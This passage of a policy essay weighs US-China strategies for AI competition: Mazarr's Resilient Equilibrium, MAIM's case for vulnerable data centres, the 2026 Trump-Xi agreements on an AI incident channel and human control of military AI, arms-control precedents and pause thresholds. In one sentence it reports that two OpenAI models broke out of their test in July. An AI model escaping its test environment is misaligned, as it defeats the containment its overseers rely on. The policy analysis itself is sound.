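Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against dangers from AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so he worries less about sudden domination than about a series of separate attacks and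 accidents. In February 2026 he warned that the first of these might come within months, and the two OpenAI models broke out of their test in July.

His strategy relies more on a gradual takeoff than Rideout does. METR's later finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed weakens that assumption, though it doesn't show that progress will come in one leap. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep if one country seemed about to leap ahead.

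MAIM's supporters and RAND's researchers disagree most directly about data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden them so that no one can gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, data centres should stay vulnerable, because a country whose AI project nobody can disrupt is free to seek dominance. Delaney says this could mean, for example, building them away from cities and not using the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also make it easier for a rival, and possibly terrorists, to steal the AI.

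A country could reduce this conflict by protecting its hospitals, power stations and nuclear forces while leaving its largest AI training centres open to inspection and possible attack. It would then be hard to conquer but unable to race to superintelligence without risking attack. But AI increasingly helps run the services a country most wants to protect, so the country would need to keep the computers running those services separate from the ones training new models.

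### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The agreements that the United States and China have made are much more modest. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Cold War superpowers set up their hotline after a nuclear crisis, but these two governments started without one. The channel could help at any takeoff speed if it is working before a crisis begins.

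In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement on 20 November (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a rare guardrail between the two rivals. Bessent said the agreement was separate from their competition over AI, so it doesn't limit how quickly either country develops the technology.

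Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. Faisal quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone defending a ship might fall under only the first phrase. Bessent also didn't say how much a human would have to do. An officer who carefully checks the evidence is involved in a decision, but so is one who has three minutes to approve each target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

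In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement is much broader, covering more of the ways a war might start, but it is less clear about which decisions it covers. It wouldn't have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because humans made every important decision in that incident.

Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping an agreement to involve humans in decisions, because drones that look identical might run software with different rules. In a slow takeoff, officials could spend years defining the terms and comparing procedures. In a fast takeoff, each side would be tempted to remove humans from decisions as soon as it suspected the other had done so.

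### Equals or a clear leader

Rivals with nearly equal power can punish each other for breaking an agreement, which makes their promises easier to believe. A clear leader can offer more and might insist on stricter terms, but its rivals have less reason to trust it. The history of arms control gives some support to both claims.

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and rejected the plan. Talks on nuclear missiles succeeded more than 20 years later, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up and each country could destroy the other.

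Rivals have sometimes kept agreements with unequal terms. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American total. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, and it had broken Japan's diplomatic codes, so its negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Battleships also took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. The treaty held for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

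An AI leader would have trouble copying this success, because rivals can't count algorithms the way they counted battleships. But it could make losing less frightening for the follower. In the last row of the pause model's table, the follower keeps a mutual pause only if C is above 3.6. If it expected to get 30 percent of the winner's gains after losing, the threshold would fall to 2.2. The leader could offer a share of its AI's output or let the follower help govern the technology, but it would have to deliver part of this before its lead became decisive.

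The best time for an agreement may therefore be when one country is ahead but can't yet break its word without being punished. In late 2026 the United States seems to be in roughly that position, with a lead of several months over a nuclear-armed China. It could use some of that lead to pause briefly without waiting for a treaty, and offer to extend the pause if China let inspectors in. This opportunity might last for years in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could end within months of the first clear sign that AI was doing the research by itself.
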